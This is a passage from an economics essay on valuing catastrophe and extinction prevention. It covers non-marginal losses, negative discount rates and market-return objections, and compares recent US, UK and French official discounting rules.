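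Suppose a disaster strikes only in the poor future and cuts consumption from 50 to 40. The marginal method multiplies the loss of 10 units by 4, the marginal utility of consumption in that future relative to today, and by the 0.1 probability of that future, which gives 4 units today. The correct value uses the full change in utility. With η = 2, utility is −1/c, so the disaster lowers utility by 1/40 − 1/50 = 0.005. An extra unit today adds 0.0001, so the disaster is equivalent to losing 50 units valued at today's marginal utility, and a 10% chance of it is equivalent to losing 5. For a loss of 40 units, the correct value is 80, while the marginal method gives 16.

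| Consumption after the disaster | Marginal method | Correct value today | Discount rate the correct value implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −1.4% |
| 40 | 4 | 5 | −1.6% |
| 25 | 10 | 20 | −2.1% |
| 10 | 16 | 80 | −3.0% |

An analyst can make the opposite mistake by starting from the world after the disaster. If people have only 10 units, each extra unit is worth 100 today, so saving 40 of them seems to be worth 400. With η = 2, the correct value is always the square root of the product of the two wrong ones, here √(16 × 400) = 80.

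### Comparing futures with and without the catastrophe

The correct method does not use a consumption discount rate. The analyst lists the possible futures with their probabilities and works out what people would consume in each, with and without the preventive measure. The value of the measure is the difference in expected utility, and future utility is discounted only if δ is positive. If the analyst knows what the measure costs, they subtract the cost from today's consumption in the case with the measure before comparing the two.

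Converting the gain into money is harder because the payment may also be non-marginal. Preventing the 40-unit loss raises expected utility by 0.008. The compensating variation is the most that people today could pay without lowering total well-being. It is 44.4 units, the solution to 1/(100 − x) = 1/100 + 0.008. The equivalent variation, the extra consumption today that would be as good as preventing the loss, is 400 units. The value of 80 differs from both because it is the utility gain divided by today's marginal utility. For the 10-unit loss, the three figures are 4.8, 5.3 and 5, so the choice of measure hardly matters.

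*Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects* (Dietz and Hepburn, 2013) uses the equivalent variation, which can fail to exist when η is above 1 because utility then has a ceiling. In the example, once the chance of the 40-unit loss reaches 12.5%, no amount of extra consumption today would be as good as preventing it. The compensating variation doesn't have this problem, because people can't pay more than they have.

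Dietz and Hepburn also work out when the marginal method is accurate enough. With η = 1, it overstates a one-off benefit worth 10% of consumption by about 5%. The relative error is about η/2 times the change as a share of consumption. With η = 2, the method misstates a loss of 1% of consumption by about 1%, which is far smaller than the uncertainty about growth.

To see how much this matters, they used DICE to value a global programme to hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million. With δ = 1% and η = 0.5, the marginal method was off by about $25 trillion, or roughly 30% of the true value. With η = 1, it gave a negative value on two of the three consumption forecasts, although the true value was positive. They add that a result so close to zero deserves little confidence, whether positive or negative. When they doubled climate sensitivity to 6°C, the true value at first rose with η, probably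 because the programme then did more to reduce inequality between dates.

The problem can also arise within a single country's economy. Dietz and Hepburn valued a hydroelectric dam in Laos, and building it cost about 10% of national consumption in some years. For values of η between 3 and 3.75, the marginal method could get the sign of the dam's value wrong.

According to Kelleher and Wagner, DICE avoids part of the problem when it is run as a complete model, because its discount rate responds to climate damage. But many estimates of the cost of carbon use a rate fixed in advance. Dietz and Hepburn cite a 2005 review by Richard Tol in which 62 of 103 estimates did so.

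Many real policies only make a catastrophe slightly less likely. Suppose a measure cuts the chance of the 40-unit loss from 10% to 9.9%. Expected utility rises by 0.00008, which is worth 0.8 units today, and the compensating variation is almost the same. The payment is marginal, so it is easy to convert into today's money. But the loss is far from marginal, so using the discount rate for the poor future would value the measure at only 0.16 units.

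### When society faces several catastrophes

The value of preventing one catastrophe also depends on what society does about the others. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with two dates and two catastrophes, each certain to halve consumption at the later date unless society prevents it. With η = 2 and no pure time preference, people would give up 33% of their consumption at both dates to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only one. If the other will also happen, they would give up 40%, because it makes them poorer and so makes each unit of consumption saved more valuable.

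Preventing both is worth 60% of consumption, less than the 80% their separate values add up to, because people who have paid to prevent the first have less left to pay for the second. Suppose each costs 35% to prevent. Preventing one raises total utility from −5 to −4.62, but preventing both is worse than preventing only one, because it raises utility only to −4.73.

In their full model, catastrophes strike at random and permanently reduce consumption. If society faces many independent threats, each worth 2% of consumption to prevent and costing 1.5%, it should prevent about 17 of them if η = 2 but only six if η = 4, because a higher η makes the sacrifice hurt more as the payments add up. The rule requires finite expected losses, so it doesn't apply to cases like the one in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

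*Environmental catastrophes and mitigation policies in a multiregion world*, by Besley and Dixit (2018), estimates that cutting the risk of climate catastrophes is worth more than 1% of GDP a year, or about $190 billion for the United States. Their model discounts expected losses at a fixed rate, so only the probability multiplied by the size of the loss matters. It therefore treats a 1% chance of losing half of all consumption the same as a 50% chance of losing 1%, although the first is about twice as bad when η = 2. Besley and Dixit ask users to enter each loss as a certainty equivalent, which would correct this, but users have to calculate the equivalent themselves.

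### Survivors and extinction

A collapse that leaves survivors lowers the discount rate on later losses to them. If consumption has fallen to 10 units by year 100, a further small loss is worth 100 times its size today, which is a discount rate of −4.6% a year. But the survivors may recover. If their consumption grew by 2% a year, it would return to today's level after 115 years, and a loss after that would count for less than the same loss today.

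An extra unit of consumption has no value after extinction because nobody is left to benefit from it. A sea wall built for the year 2200, for example, is worth something only if there are people in 2200. Extinction therefore differs from extreme poverty, in which marginal utility rises toward infinity as consumption falls to zero.

The possibility of extinction raises the discount rate. If the hazard rate is h, the chance that humanity survives for t years is e^(−ht). Multiplying each year's utility by this chance has the same effect as adding h to δ. Menahem Yaari showed in 1965 that a person who might die at any time has the same reason to discount, and Stern applied the idea to humanity. His δ of 0.1% implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century.

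A risk of collapse has the opposite effect. The table gives the value of a dollar that people are certain to receive in 100 years if humanity survives. It starts from the two-state example and moves a small probability from the rich future to one in which people have only 10 units.

| Chance of collapse | Value today, no extinction risk | Value today, 0.1% hazard | Discount rate with the hazard |
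|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.46 | $0.41 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | $0.51 | $0.46 | 0.8% |
| 1% | $1.46 | $1.32 | −0.3% |
| 5% | $5.45 | $4.93 | −1.6% |

A one-in-2,000 chance of a collapse that leaves people with 10 units is enough to cancel the effect of a 9.5% chance of extinction. If the collapse left them with 25 units, its probability would have to be about one in 330.

The same contrast appears in a steadily growing economy. If there is a yearly chance q that consumption falls permanently to a share s of its previous level, the rate for a sure loss is

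r = h + ηg − q(s^(−η) − 1).

With η = 2, a collapse with probability q lowers the discount rate by 3q if consumption falls to half its previous level, by 99q if it falls to a tenth, and by 9,999q if it falls to a hundredth. Extinction with the same probability raises the rate by q. The discount rate is therefore a bad measure of how terrible a catastrophe is, because it reflects the value of one more unit of consumption in the world that follows, which is very high if people are starving and zero if no one is left.

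Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, accepts a hazard rate in δ only if the danger is roughly constant and doesn't depend on policy. He thinks few dangers qualify. Technology could help protect us from asteroids. Nearby supernovae are beyond our control, but they are so unlikely each year that they justify only a negligible rate. His condition is slightly too strict, since it is enough that the policy being evaluated doesn't change the hazard. A nuclear waste store doesn't affect the risk of an asteroid, so someone evaluating the store can include that risk in δ even if a space agency could reduce it.

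Evaluating a policy that changes the hazard requires valuing survival directly. The usual utility function with η = 2 is negative at every level of consumption, so if extinction counts as zero, it looks better than any life. Adding a constant to utility fixes this without changing any discount rate. One way to set the constant is to choose a neutral level of consumption, at which a life is only just worth living.

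If the neutral level is 5 units, each year of life lost to extinction in the poor future is worth 1,800 of today's units per person, compared with 800 for a collapse from 50 units to 10. If the neutral level is 20, the loss from extinction is only 300, and the collapse is worse because it leaves people with lives not worth living. Changing the neutral level doesn't affect the discount rates in the table.

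### Does extinction risk weaken the case for prevention?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, ask how people should discount if the only reasons to do so are their own mortality and the risk of extinction. In their model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying and humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies next year's utility by (1 − M)(1 − m). Someone who cares about their whole family line also multiplies by 1 + b, where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, the discount factor becomes 1 − M, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

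For example, suppose the yearly death rate is 1.2% and the extinction hazard is 0.1%. The selfish person discounts utility at about 1.3% a year and the family at 0.1%. If both come to believe the hazard is 0.5%, each rate rises by 0.4 percentage points. For the family, the value of a unit of utility 50 years away falls from 95% to 78% of a unit today.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the danger makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities and funding certain kinds of safety research. But that exception covers every measure meant to prevent extinction. The paradox applies to other long-term investments, and perhaps to the politics of societies that become more short-sighted in general.

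Other extinction risks make preventing any one of them less valuable, because they shorten the future that prevention would protect. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity survives for another 1,000 years on average, so removing a one-off 0.1% chance of extinction this year adds about one year to humanity's expected survival. At a hazard of 1% a year, the average is 100 years, and the same measure adds about a tenth of a year. In Martin and Pindyck's example, by contrast, a background risk of poverty makes preventing another catastrophe more valuable.

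### Is preventing extinction uniquely valuable?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes, which were peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, because only extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that his argument assumes the population would recover from anything short of extinction. They test this assumption with three models of how many children people have, and they don't discount future lives.

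In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a catastrophe, the survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until the population is back to its old size. If social norms determine family size instead, nothing brings the population back, and a catastrophe that kills half of all people leaves half as many from then on.

In the third model, by Gary Becker and Robert Barro, each survivor has more capital after many deaths. This makes people richer, so they can afford more children, but it also raises wages, so they lose more income when they spend time raising children. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the population partly recovers from a shock that kills fewer than about 13% of people, but a larger shock has a disproportionately large long-run effect.

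A catastrophe that destroys people and capital in equal proportion is more likely to have permanent effects. Alexandrie and Eden's example is a nuclear war that kills half of all people and destroys half of all capital. Wages and wealth per head stay the same, so survivors have no economic reason to have larger families.

They compare risks by dividing the share of all future lives lost in a catastrophe by the share of present lives lost. This ratio is 1 for both extinction and the nuclear war. In the third model, it is highest for shocks that kill about 35% of people. Extinction would eliminate twice as many future lives as the war, but because the ratios are equal, an extra dollar spent on preventing the war could do as much good as one spent on preventing extinction.

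This conclusion depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that governments divide their spending between risks in the best way for people alive today. If they neglect extinction risks more than others, the ratio gives the wrong ranking. The second is that the influences on family size never change. If a catastrophe instead halves the population for 200 years, after which it recovers completely, and the hazard rate is 0.1%, the loss is about 9% of expected future lives and the ratio is 0.18 instead of 1.

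Alexandrie and Eden also calculate the effect of combining bed nets, which save a life for about $5,000, with $40,000 of capital for each person saved. If there will be 10²⁴ future lives, every $100 spent this way adds 275 billion more, which is over 1,000 times an existing estimate for biosecurity. They rightly warn against taking this figure literally. It depends on the assumption that one extra family today makes the population proportionally larger forever.

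### What prevention is worth to people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments can justify spending much more on catastrophic risks without valuing future generations at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the total is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade.

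They propose measures such as better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation then goes as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
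2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate is a reduction of 0.5 points. With that reduction, a higher value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

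The calculation works at a 7% rate only because the benefit comes soon. Replacing 7% with −1.4% would roughly double the benefit's present value over ten years, but multiply it by about 3,500 over a century. The valuation of lives is also sound here, because the $7 million comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, and 0.055 points is a small reduction.

The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the least certain number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by arguing that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 worlds like ours. With their most cautious values, the measures break even if they lower the risk by 0.06 points, about a thirtieth of the estimated total. That seems a modest requirement, although nobody can test it against past catastrophes of this size.

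If governments count only the lives saved now, they have little reason to build refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. A refuge saves few lives but might turn extinction into a collapse with survivors. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. At $5 per American, this would raise $1.65 billion a year. They reject unlimited spending on behalf of future generations because they think no democratic government could sustain it.

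### Tarsney's objection to a single rate

Tarsney argues that a discount rate is a poor proxy for the things that matter in climate policy. The growth term in the Ramsey rule uses time to represent how rich people will be, which can be badly misleading over centuries. In one example, two people will each have half of his present consumption, one in 50 years and the other in 100. With η = 1, giving either of them a unit of consumption does twice as much good as giving it to him. The corresponding discount rates are −1.4% a year for the first person and −0.7% for the second, although the two gifts are equally valuable.

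He also objects that the worst effects of warming aren't small cuts in consumption. Suppose someone would otherwise live for 100 years and consume $50,000 a year. In his example, cutting their consumption to $40,000 a year reduces their lifetime well-being by 10%, while cutting their life to 80 years reduces it by 20%, even though total consumption falls by the same amount in both cases. The declining value of extra consumption reduces only the first loss, so the prospect that people will be richer in the future is no reason to discount deaths. The discount rate is even less suited to measuring the loss from extinction.

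He would account separately for ordinary consumption, irreplaceable environmental goods, harms that fall mostly on the poor, lost lives, and the risk of a global catastrophe. He would also separate costs to the rich from costs to the poor, and decide openly how much we should be expected to give up for future generations.

A defender of Dasgupta's approach can accept most of this, because a correct expected-utility calculation needs no consumption discount rate. In that calculation, a gift to either of Tarsney's two people is worth 2 units, and the rates of −1.4% and −0.7% only restate that result. The calculation can also count an early death as fewer years of life and extinction as the absence of everyone who would have lived later. The objection therefore defeats the practice of applying one rate to every kind of harm, but not a negative rate that an analyst has derived from a forecast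 and uses only for small changes in consumption.

The calculation still needs a value for survival, and people who agree about η and δ may disagree about that value. Separate accounts make such disagreements easier to see, but a government choosing a policy must still weigh the accounts against each other, even if it refuses to do the calculation. *On discounting non-marginal policy decisions and cost-benefit analysis of climate-change policy* makes a related point about safe minimum standards, which limit environmental damage without comparing costs and benefits. Someone has to choose the limit, and the choice is largely arbitrary.

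## Checking a negative rate against market returns and government practice

A government that used a rate of −1% would pay up to $2.7 million today to prevent a $1 million loss in 100 years. But if it could invest at 4% a year, about $18,000 would grow to $1 million by then, and future people could spend that on repairs or keep it as compensation. Spending $2 million on prevention would save those people $1 million, while investing the same amount would leave them $109 million.

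The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach make this objection in their 2010 book *Climate Change Justice*, and Nordhaus's case for a gradual climate policy follows similar reasoning. Prevention and the fund help the same people at the same date, so the ethical parameters δ and η and the poverty of those people don't affect which of the two they would prefer. A negative rate makes the fund look better, because at −1% a dollar that grows to $54.60 in a century is worth $148 today.

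Gollier accepts the general form of the argument. If society can invest any amount in something certain to pay $4 in 35 years for each dollar, no safe project with a lower return is worth funding. This is especially clear when the project would take money from the better investment.

The 4% return in the objection is uncertain, however. According to Gollier, safe debt in western countries paid about 1% a year after inflation over the last century or so, while shares paid about 6 points more. Safe returns are somewhat higher now. Freeman and Groom (2026) report in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study for the British Treasury, that in June 2026 inflation-protected government bonds yielded 1.7% a year over 10 years, 2.2% over 30 and 2.0% over 40. At 2.0%, about £450,000 invested now would cover a sure loss of £1 million in 40 years. Bond prices are therefore good evidence against a negative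 rate for a sure loss in the next few decades, but few bonds run for much longer than that.

### Storing goods

Even without any safe investment, people could store goods. Suppose a sure unit of consumption in 100 years is worth four units today, which is a rate of −1.4% a year. If goods can be stored for free without spoiling, society can give up one unit now and consume it in 100 years, a net gain worth three units today. It should keep storing goods until consumption today has fallen enough, and later consumption has risen enough, to bring the rate up to zero. If stored goods lose 1% a year, storage would keep the rate from staying below −1%.

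Adding costless storage to Dasgupta's model would remove its negative rates. With an expected return of 4%, η = 3 and a volatility of 15%, the model's risk-free rate is −2.8%. With storage, under the usual formula for dividing wealth between a safe and a risky asset, society would put ln(1.04)/(ησ²), or 58%, of its wealth into capital and store the other 42%. The risk-free rate would then be zero.

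That store would equal more than ten years of output, since it is 42% of wealth and output in the model is 4% of wealth. No society has kept anything like that much. Much of what people consume is services, which nobody can store, and food rots and machines rust. Financial assets don't help society as a whole either, because a bond or a gold bar lets its owner buy goods from somebody else in a poor future but doesn't add to the goods that exist.

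Negative real yields on American government bonds in the 2010s suggest that storage is costly in practice. The evidence is imperfect because central banks were buying bonds on a huge scale, which Freeman and Groom give as one reason British yields fell so far below the official discount rate.

Storage also limits the discount rate only for a sure loss. In the earlier two-state example, where people end up with either four times or half of today's consumption, a sure future unit is worth 0.46 units today, so nobody would want to store anything. A loss of 10 units that happens only in the poor future has a discount rate of −1.4% and is worth 4 units today. Covering it from storage would mean setting aside 10 units, which is more than the loss is worth today, so the option to store doesn't rule out the negative rate.

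### Returns that leave out pollution

Dasgupta's first reply to the market argument is that unpriced pollution can make the social return on an investment negative while its owners still profit. He says that, for all we know, this is true of energy-intensive activities today.

He is almost certainly right about coal. A coal plant emits roughly a ton of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity, which might sell for $60. Gollier reports the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimates of the damage from a ton emitted in 2020 as $120 at a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. Even the lowest estimate is twice the price of the electricity.

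The average return is harder to make negative. The world emits roughly 38 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels and produces roughly $110 trillion of output, with capital worth about three and a half years of output. That is about 10 kilograms of emissions a year for each $100 of capital. At $190 a ton, the damage is $1.90 a year, which would cut a 4% return to 2.1%. At $340 a ton, the return would be 0.6%. It falls below zero only if a ton does more than about $400 of damage. Estimates that high usually depend on a low discount rate, so using them to justify a negative rate is partly circular.

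These sums leave out other kinds of damage, such as lost forests and fisheries, which would lower the return further. But the objector can choose where to invest, and a fund that bought wind farms or paid for schools would avoid most of the problem. Unpriced pollution is therefore only a weak reason to think that no good alternative investment exists.

### Charging projects for the capital they use

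Dasgupta's second reply is to keep the low discount rate but assign a higher cost to the capital that projects use. When an economy saves too little, the return on capital, k, is higher than the consumption discount rate, r. Many economists would then discount projects at k because they fear that low-yielding projects will crowd out high-yielding ones. Dasgupta would discount at r and multiply the cost of the capital a project uses by its shadow price, P, which is the present value of the consumption that a unit of capital would otherwise have produced.

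To find P, suppose society keeps a share s of its wealth each year and consumes the rest. One extra unit of capital adds 1 − s to consumption now. The part that society keeps grows to s(1+k) by next year, when people again consume a share 1 − s of it, and so on. The extra consumption in year t is therefore (1−s)[s(1+k)]^t. Discounting each year's amount at r and adding them up gives

P = (1−s)(1+r) / [1 + r − s(1+k)].

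Stephen Marglin derived this formula in 1963. Since s(1+k) is one plus the growth rate g, the version for continuous time is simpler:

P = (k − g) / (r − g).

If the return is 4%, consumption grows 1% a year, δ = 0 and η = 2, then the discount rate is 2% and P = 3/1 = 3. An extra dollar of capital adds 3 cents to consumption in the first year, and that amount grows 1% a year. At a 2% discount rate, these additions are worth $3 today. If society saved as much as it should, the return r would equal the discount rate k and P would be 1.

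A $1 million loss in 100 years is worth $135,000 today at 2%. If preventing it takes money entirely from investment, society should spend no more than a third of that, or $45,000. If only a quarter of the money comes from investment and the rest from consumption, each dollar costs society $1.50 and the limit is $90,000. Both limits are well above the $18,000 in the objection.

The gap arises because the objector's fund reinvests all its returns for a century, while people in this economy consume three of the four percentage points that capital earns. After 100 years, a dollar left in ordinary investment would become $2.72 of capital, compared with $54.60 in the fund. A project that displaces ordinary investment therefore takes much less from distant generations than the 4% return suggests.

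This reply fails when consumption is falling. The formula gives a finite price only if r is higher than g, and Dasgupta guarantees this by assuming that the economy saves enough to grow. Suppose capital earns a riskless 4% a year but people consume 5% of their wealth every year, so wealth and consumption both shrink by 1% a year. The discount rate is then −2%. An extra dollar of capital adds 5 cents to consumption in the first year and 1% less in each later year, but the value of each cent rises by 2% a year. The total value is $8.59 over the first 100 years and $32 over the first 200, and it keeps growing without limit.

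With δ = 0 and η above 1, every lasting decline gives the same result in this model, because r = ηg is lower than g whenever g is negative. No prevention project paid for out of investment could pass the test. The objectors are right about such a society, because if its capital earns a sure 4%, the best thing it can do for its poorer descendants is to stop running that capital down. A negative rate can justify prevention over investment only if capital can't be relied on to earn a good return in the futures that matter.

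### What the fund would hold in a poor future

Capital usually earns low returns in futures where people are poor, which is why investors demand a higher average return on shares than on safe bonds. The objection to a negative rate compares an expected loss with an average return, which does not show that returns tend to be low when people are poor.

In the two-state example, suppose a fund earns an average of 4% a year over the next century and, like consumption, is worth eight times as much in the rich future as in the poor one. A dollar invested today becomes $59.80 in the rich future and $7.48 in the poor one, for an expected value of $54.60. The loss to cover is $10 and occurs only in the poor future, so the expected loss is $1.

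An analyst who discounts that dollar at 4% would conclude that investing 1.8 cents is enough to compensate future people. In the poor future, that investment would have grown to only 14 cents, but people would need $10. The government would have to invest $1.34, or 73 times as much, to provide $10 in that future.

However, prevention is the better choice only if it costs less than about $1.34. The loss is worth $4 today at the rate of −1.4%, but a fund of $1.34 covers it and also leaves people $80 in the rich future. The fund would cost as much as the $4 that the negative rate allows only if each dollar in it grew to no more than $2.50 in the poor future, a return of 0.9% a year.

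The choice therefore depends on what capital earns in the poor future. Returns might well be below 0.9% during a century of decline, especially one caused by war or a damaged climate. If a dollar in the fund only kept its value, covering the loss would cost $10, and prevention would be the better choice at any cost up to $4. An analyst can estimate this return directly by valuing the fund in each future, in the same way as the loss.

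In Dasgupta's model, which is the extreme case, capital still earns 4% on average when the risk-free rate is −0.4%. Yet society gains nothing by investing another dollar, because the returns come mostly in futures where people are already rich.

### Would anyone pay the compensation?

If nobody sets up the fund, future people get neither prevention nor money. The choice is then between prevention and more consumption today, and the Ramsey rate is the right one for that choice. A defender of the objection can answer that voters who won't pay into a fund probably won't pay for prevention either. But an official deciding on a single dam or waste store may be able to approve the project, and usually can't create a century-long fund.

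Prevention is also harder to undo than saving in a fund. No later government can spend the benefit of a well-sealed nuclear waste store, but a fund lasts a century only if some 20 or more governments in a row leave it alone. If there is a constant 2% chance each year that a government empties the fund, its expected return falls from 4% to 2%, and it has only a 14% chance of surviving 100 years. The chance would have to be 5% a year for the expected return to match a discount rate of −1%, and the fund would then last 20 years on average. Norway's oil fund, probably the best-known example, received its first deposit in 1996 and is still growing. The risk of a government emptying a fund therefore justifies a rate well below 4% but would rarely justify a negative one by itself.

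But governments are most likely to take money from a fund for other uses when incomes are falling, which is when a loss that accompanies low growth would arrive. This makes the fund an even worse match for such losses. The money would also have to reach the people who suffer them. A British or American fund would normally belong to British or American citizens, while many of the losses from warming will fall on poor people in the tropics.

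Money can't make up for some losses. Freeman and Groom say that when people's well-being depends on things that consumption can't replace, analysts need other ways to value them. This weakens the case for the fund, but it doesn't support a negative consumption discount rate, which doesn't apply to such losses either.

### What governments do

The United States has reversed its policy on discounting in the last three years. From 2003 to 2023, the main rate for judging regulations was 7%, with 3% as an alternative. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for federal agencies, replaced both with 2% in Circular A-4. Its companion for public spending, OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023), started from a real ten-year interest rate of 1.7%, then added 0.3 percentage points for a change in the inflation measure and a default risk premium of 1.1 points.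 It also let agencies consider a different premium for their own kind of risk.

OMB withdrew the new Circular A-4 in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. OIRA, the OMB office that reviews regulations, now uses a 7% discount rate to add up the costs and savings of deregulation, according to its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. The Environmental Protection Agency dropped the 2% rate from the instructions for COBRA, one of its tools for valuing cleaner air, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

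The engineering firm Michael Baker International (2026) told applicants in a webinar that the 7% rate is also back for federal grants that help towns prepare for floods and other disasters, and that projects would need to show stronger and more immediate benefits. At 7%, $1 of flood damage prevented 30 years from now counts as 13 cents, compared with 40 cents at the 3.1% rate implied by the 2023 circular. Flood defences may do more good in hard times, when a town can't easily afford to rebuild, so a rate meant for risky private investment is a strange choice for them.

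Some American rates are lower. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) set 3.25% for water projects in the 2026 fiscal year. OMB also publishes rates based on government borrowing costs, ranging from 3.4% for three years to 4.1% for thirty before subtracting inflation (OMB, 2026). The OMB rates are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, and OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) rules out using them for regulation or for the benefits and costs of public investment.

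Until 2003, Britain based its discount rate on the return on private capital, as the objectors recommend. The Treasury then switched to the Ramsey rule in the Green Book, its manual for judging public spending. According to HM Treasury, the rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, and since 2018 calculations have stopped at 125 years.

In December 2025 the Treasury asked Freeman and Groom whether this system undervalued long-term benefits. They recommended δ = 0.5%, η = 1.25 and growth of 1.5%, and subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the risk of rare economic disasters. That gives 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidelines. They then added 1 percentage point for the risk of an average public project. Because δ and the disaster allowance cancel out, the Ramsey estimate would be negative only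 if they expected consumption per person to fall.

Freeman and Groom also recommended a lower rate for what they call social insurance projects, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. The rate starts at 1.5% and falls to 0.75% after 75 years. As with a negative β, they reasoned that the rate should be lower because these projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing worst.

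Chancellor John Healey cut the headline discount rate to 3% in the Budget of October 2026. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. Even the social insurance rate that Freeman and Groom proposed never falls below zero.

They also lower the rate only modestly for social insurance. They put the β of an average public project at 0.4 to 0.5 and give it a premium of 1 point, so each unit of β adds a little over 2 points to the rate. The −0.5-point premium for social insurance then corresponds to a β of about −0.2. The rate would be negative only if β were below about −0.9 in the first 30 years, or below about −0.6 after year 75.

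Lowering the yearly discount rate is an awkward way to value this kind of protection. With η = 1.25, if a pandemic halved consumption, an extra pound would do 2.4 times as much good as it would without the pandemic, whether the pandemic came in five years or in 50. Cutting the rate by 1.5 points raises the value of a benefit ten years away by only 16%, and the value reaches 2.4 times its original level only for a benefit about 58 years away. A lower rate would therefore still undervalue protection against a disaster that might come soon. Freeman and Groom recommend a full comparison of well-being for the largest projects and for effects beyond 125 years, and that method would suit these cases too.

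Gollier describes France as the only country that sets official discount rates with the β formula. For short maturities, the French rate is 1.2% plus 2% times β, so a project with a β below −0.6 would get a negative rate. In practice, many evaluators find β hard to estimate, and most use the average rate of 3.2%.

The table compares the present value of an expected loss of $1 million in 100 years under these rules.

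| Rule | Rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| US regulation, 2003 circular (back in force) | 7%, or 3% as an alternative | $1,150 or $52,000 |
| US regulation, 2023 circular (withdrawn) | 2% | $138,000 |
| UK before the 2026 change | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | $51,000 |
| UK review, standard projects | 3%, falling to 2.25% | $78,000 |
| UK review, social insurance | 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | $339,000 |
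| France, average project | 3.2% | $43,000 |
| France, β = −1 | −0.8% | $2.2 million |

(The French figures apply the short-term parameters to the whole century.)

None of the official rates in these documents is negative. The −0.8% is only what the French formula implies for a hypothetical project. The lack of negative official rates is weak evidence against the theory, because governments choose these rates mainly for roads, hospitals and regulations in economies they expect to grow. Freeman and Groom recommend reviewing the British rate early if real bond yields stay negative for a sustained period, since that might mean growth forecasts are too high.

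### What a single rate costs

Most countries still use one rate for every project, whatever its β, and 24% of about 1,000 economists in a survey that Gollier cites support this. With the French numbers, the formula gives a rate of 5.7% for the β of 2.27 that Gollier reports for American railways. A rail project that returns 4% on average should fail, but it passes at the single rate of 3.2%. The hospital β of −0.32 gives a rate of about 0.6%, so a hospital that returns 2% should pass, but it fails at the single rate. Using one rate therefore leads a country to choose too many projects that do well in good times and too few that help in bad ones.

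Gollier's 2025 paper on the welfare cost of ignoring β builds a model economy with a very large number of possible investments, which differ in expected return and in how closely their benefits follow national income. It compares the outcome when investors use discount rates that depend on β with the outcome when they apply one rate to all investments. The loss from using one rate is equivalent to a permanent cut in consumption of between 15% and 45%, depending on which common discounting system he assumes.

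The size of the estimate depends partly on the scope of the model, in which a single rate distorts the choice of investments across the whole economy. Many private companies do use one rate for all their projects, but a government that corrected only its own rates would recover only part of the loss. The estimate also depends on how many good low-β projects are unfunded, which is unknown. The direction of the mistake is much more certain than its size. A single positive rate most disadvantages projects that would protect people if growth fails.
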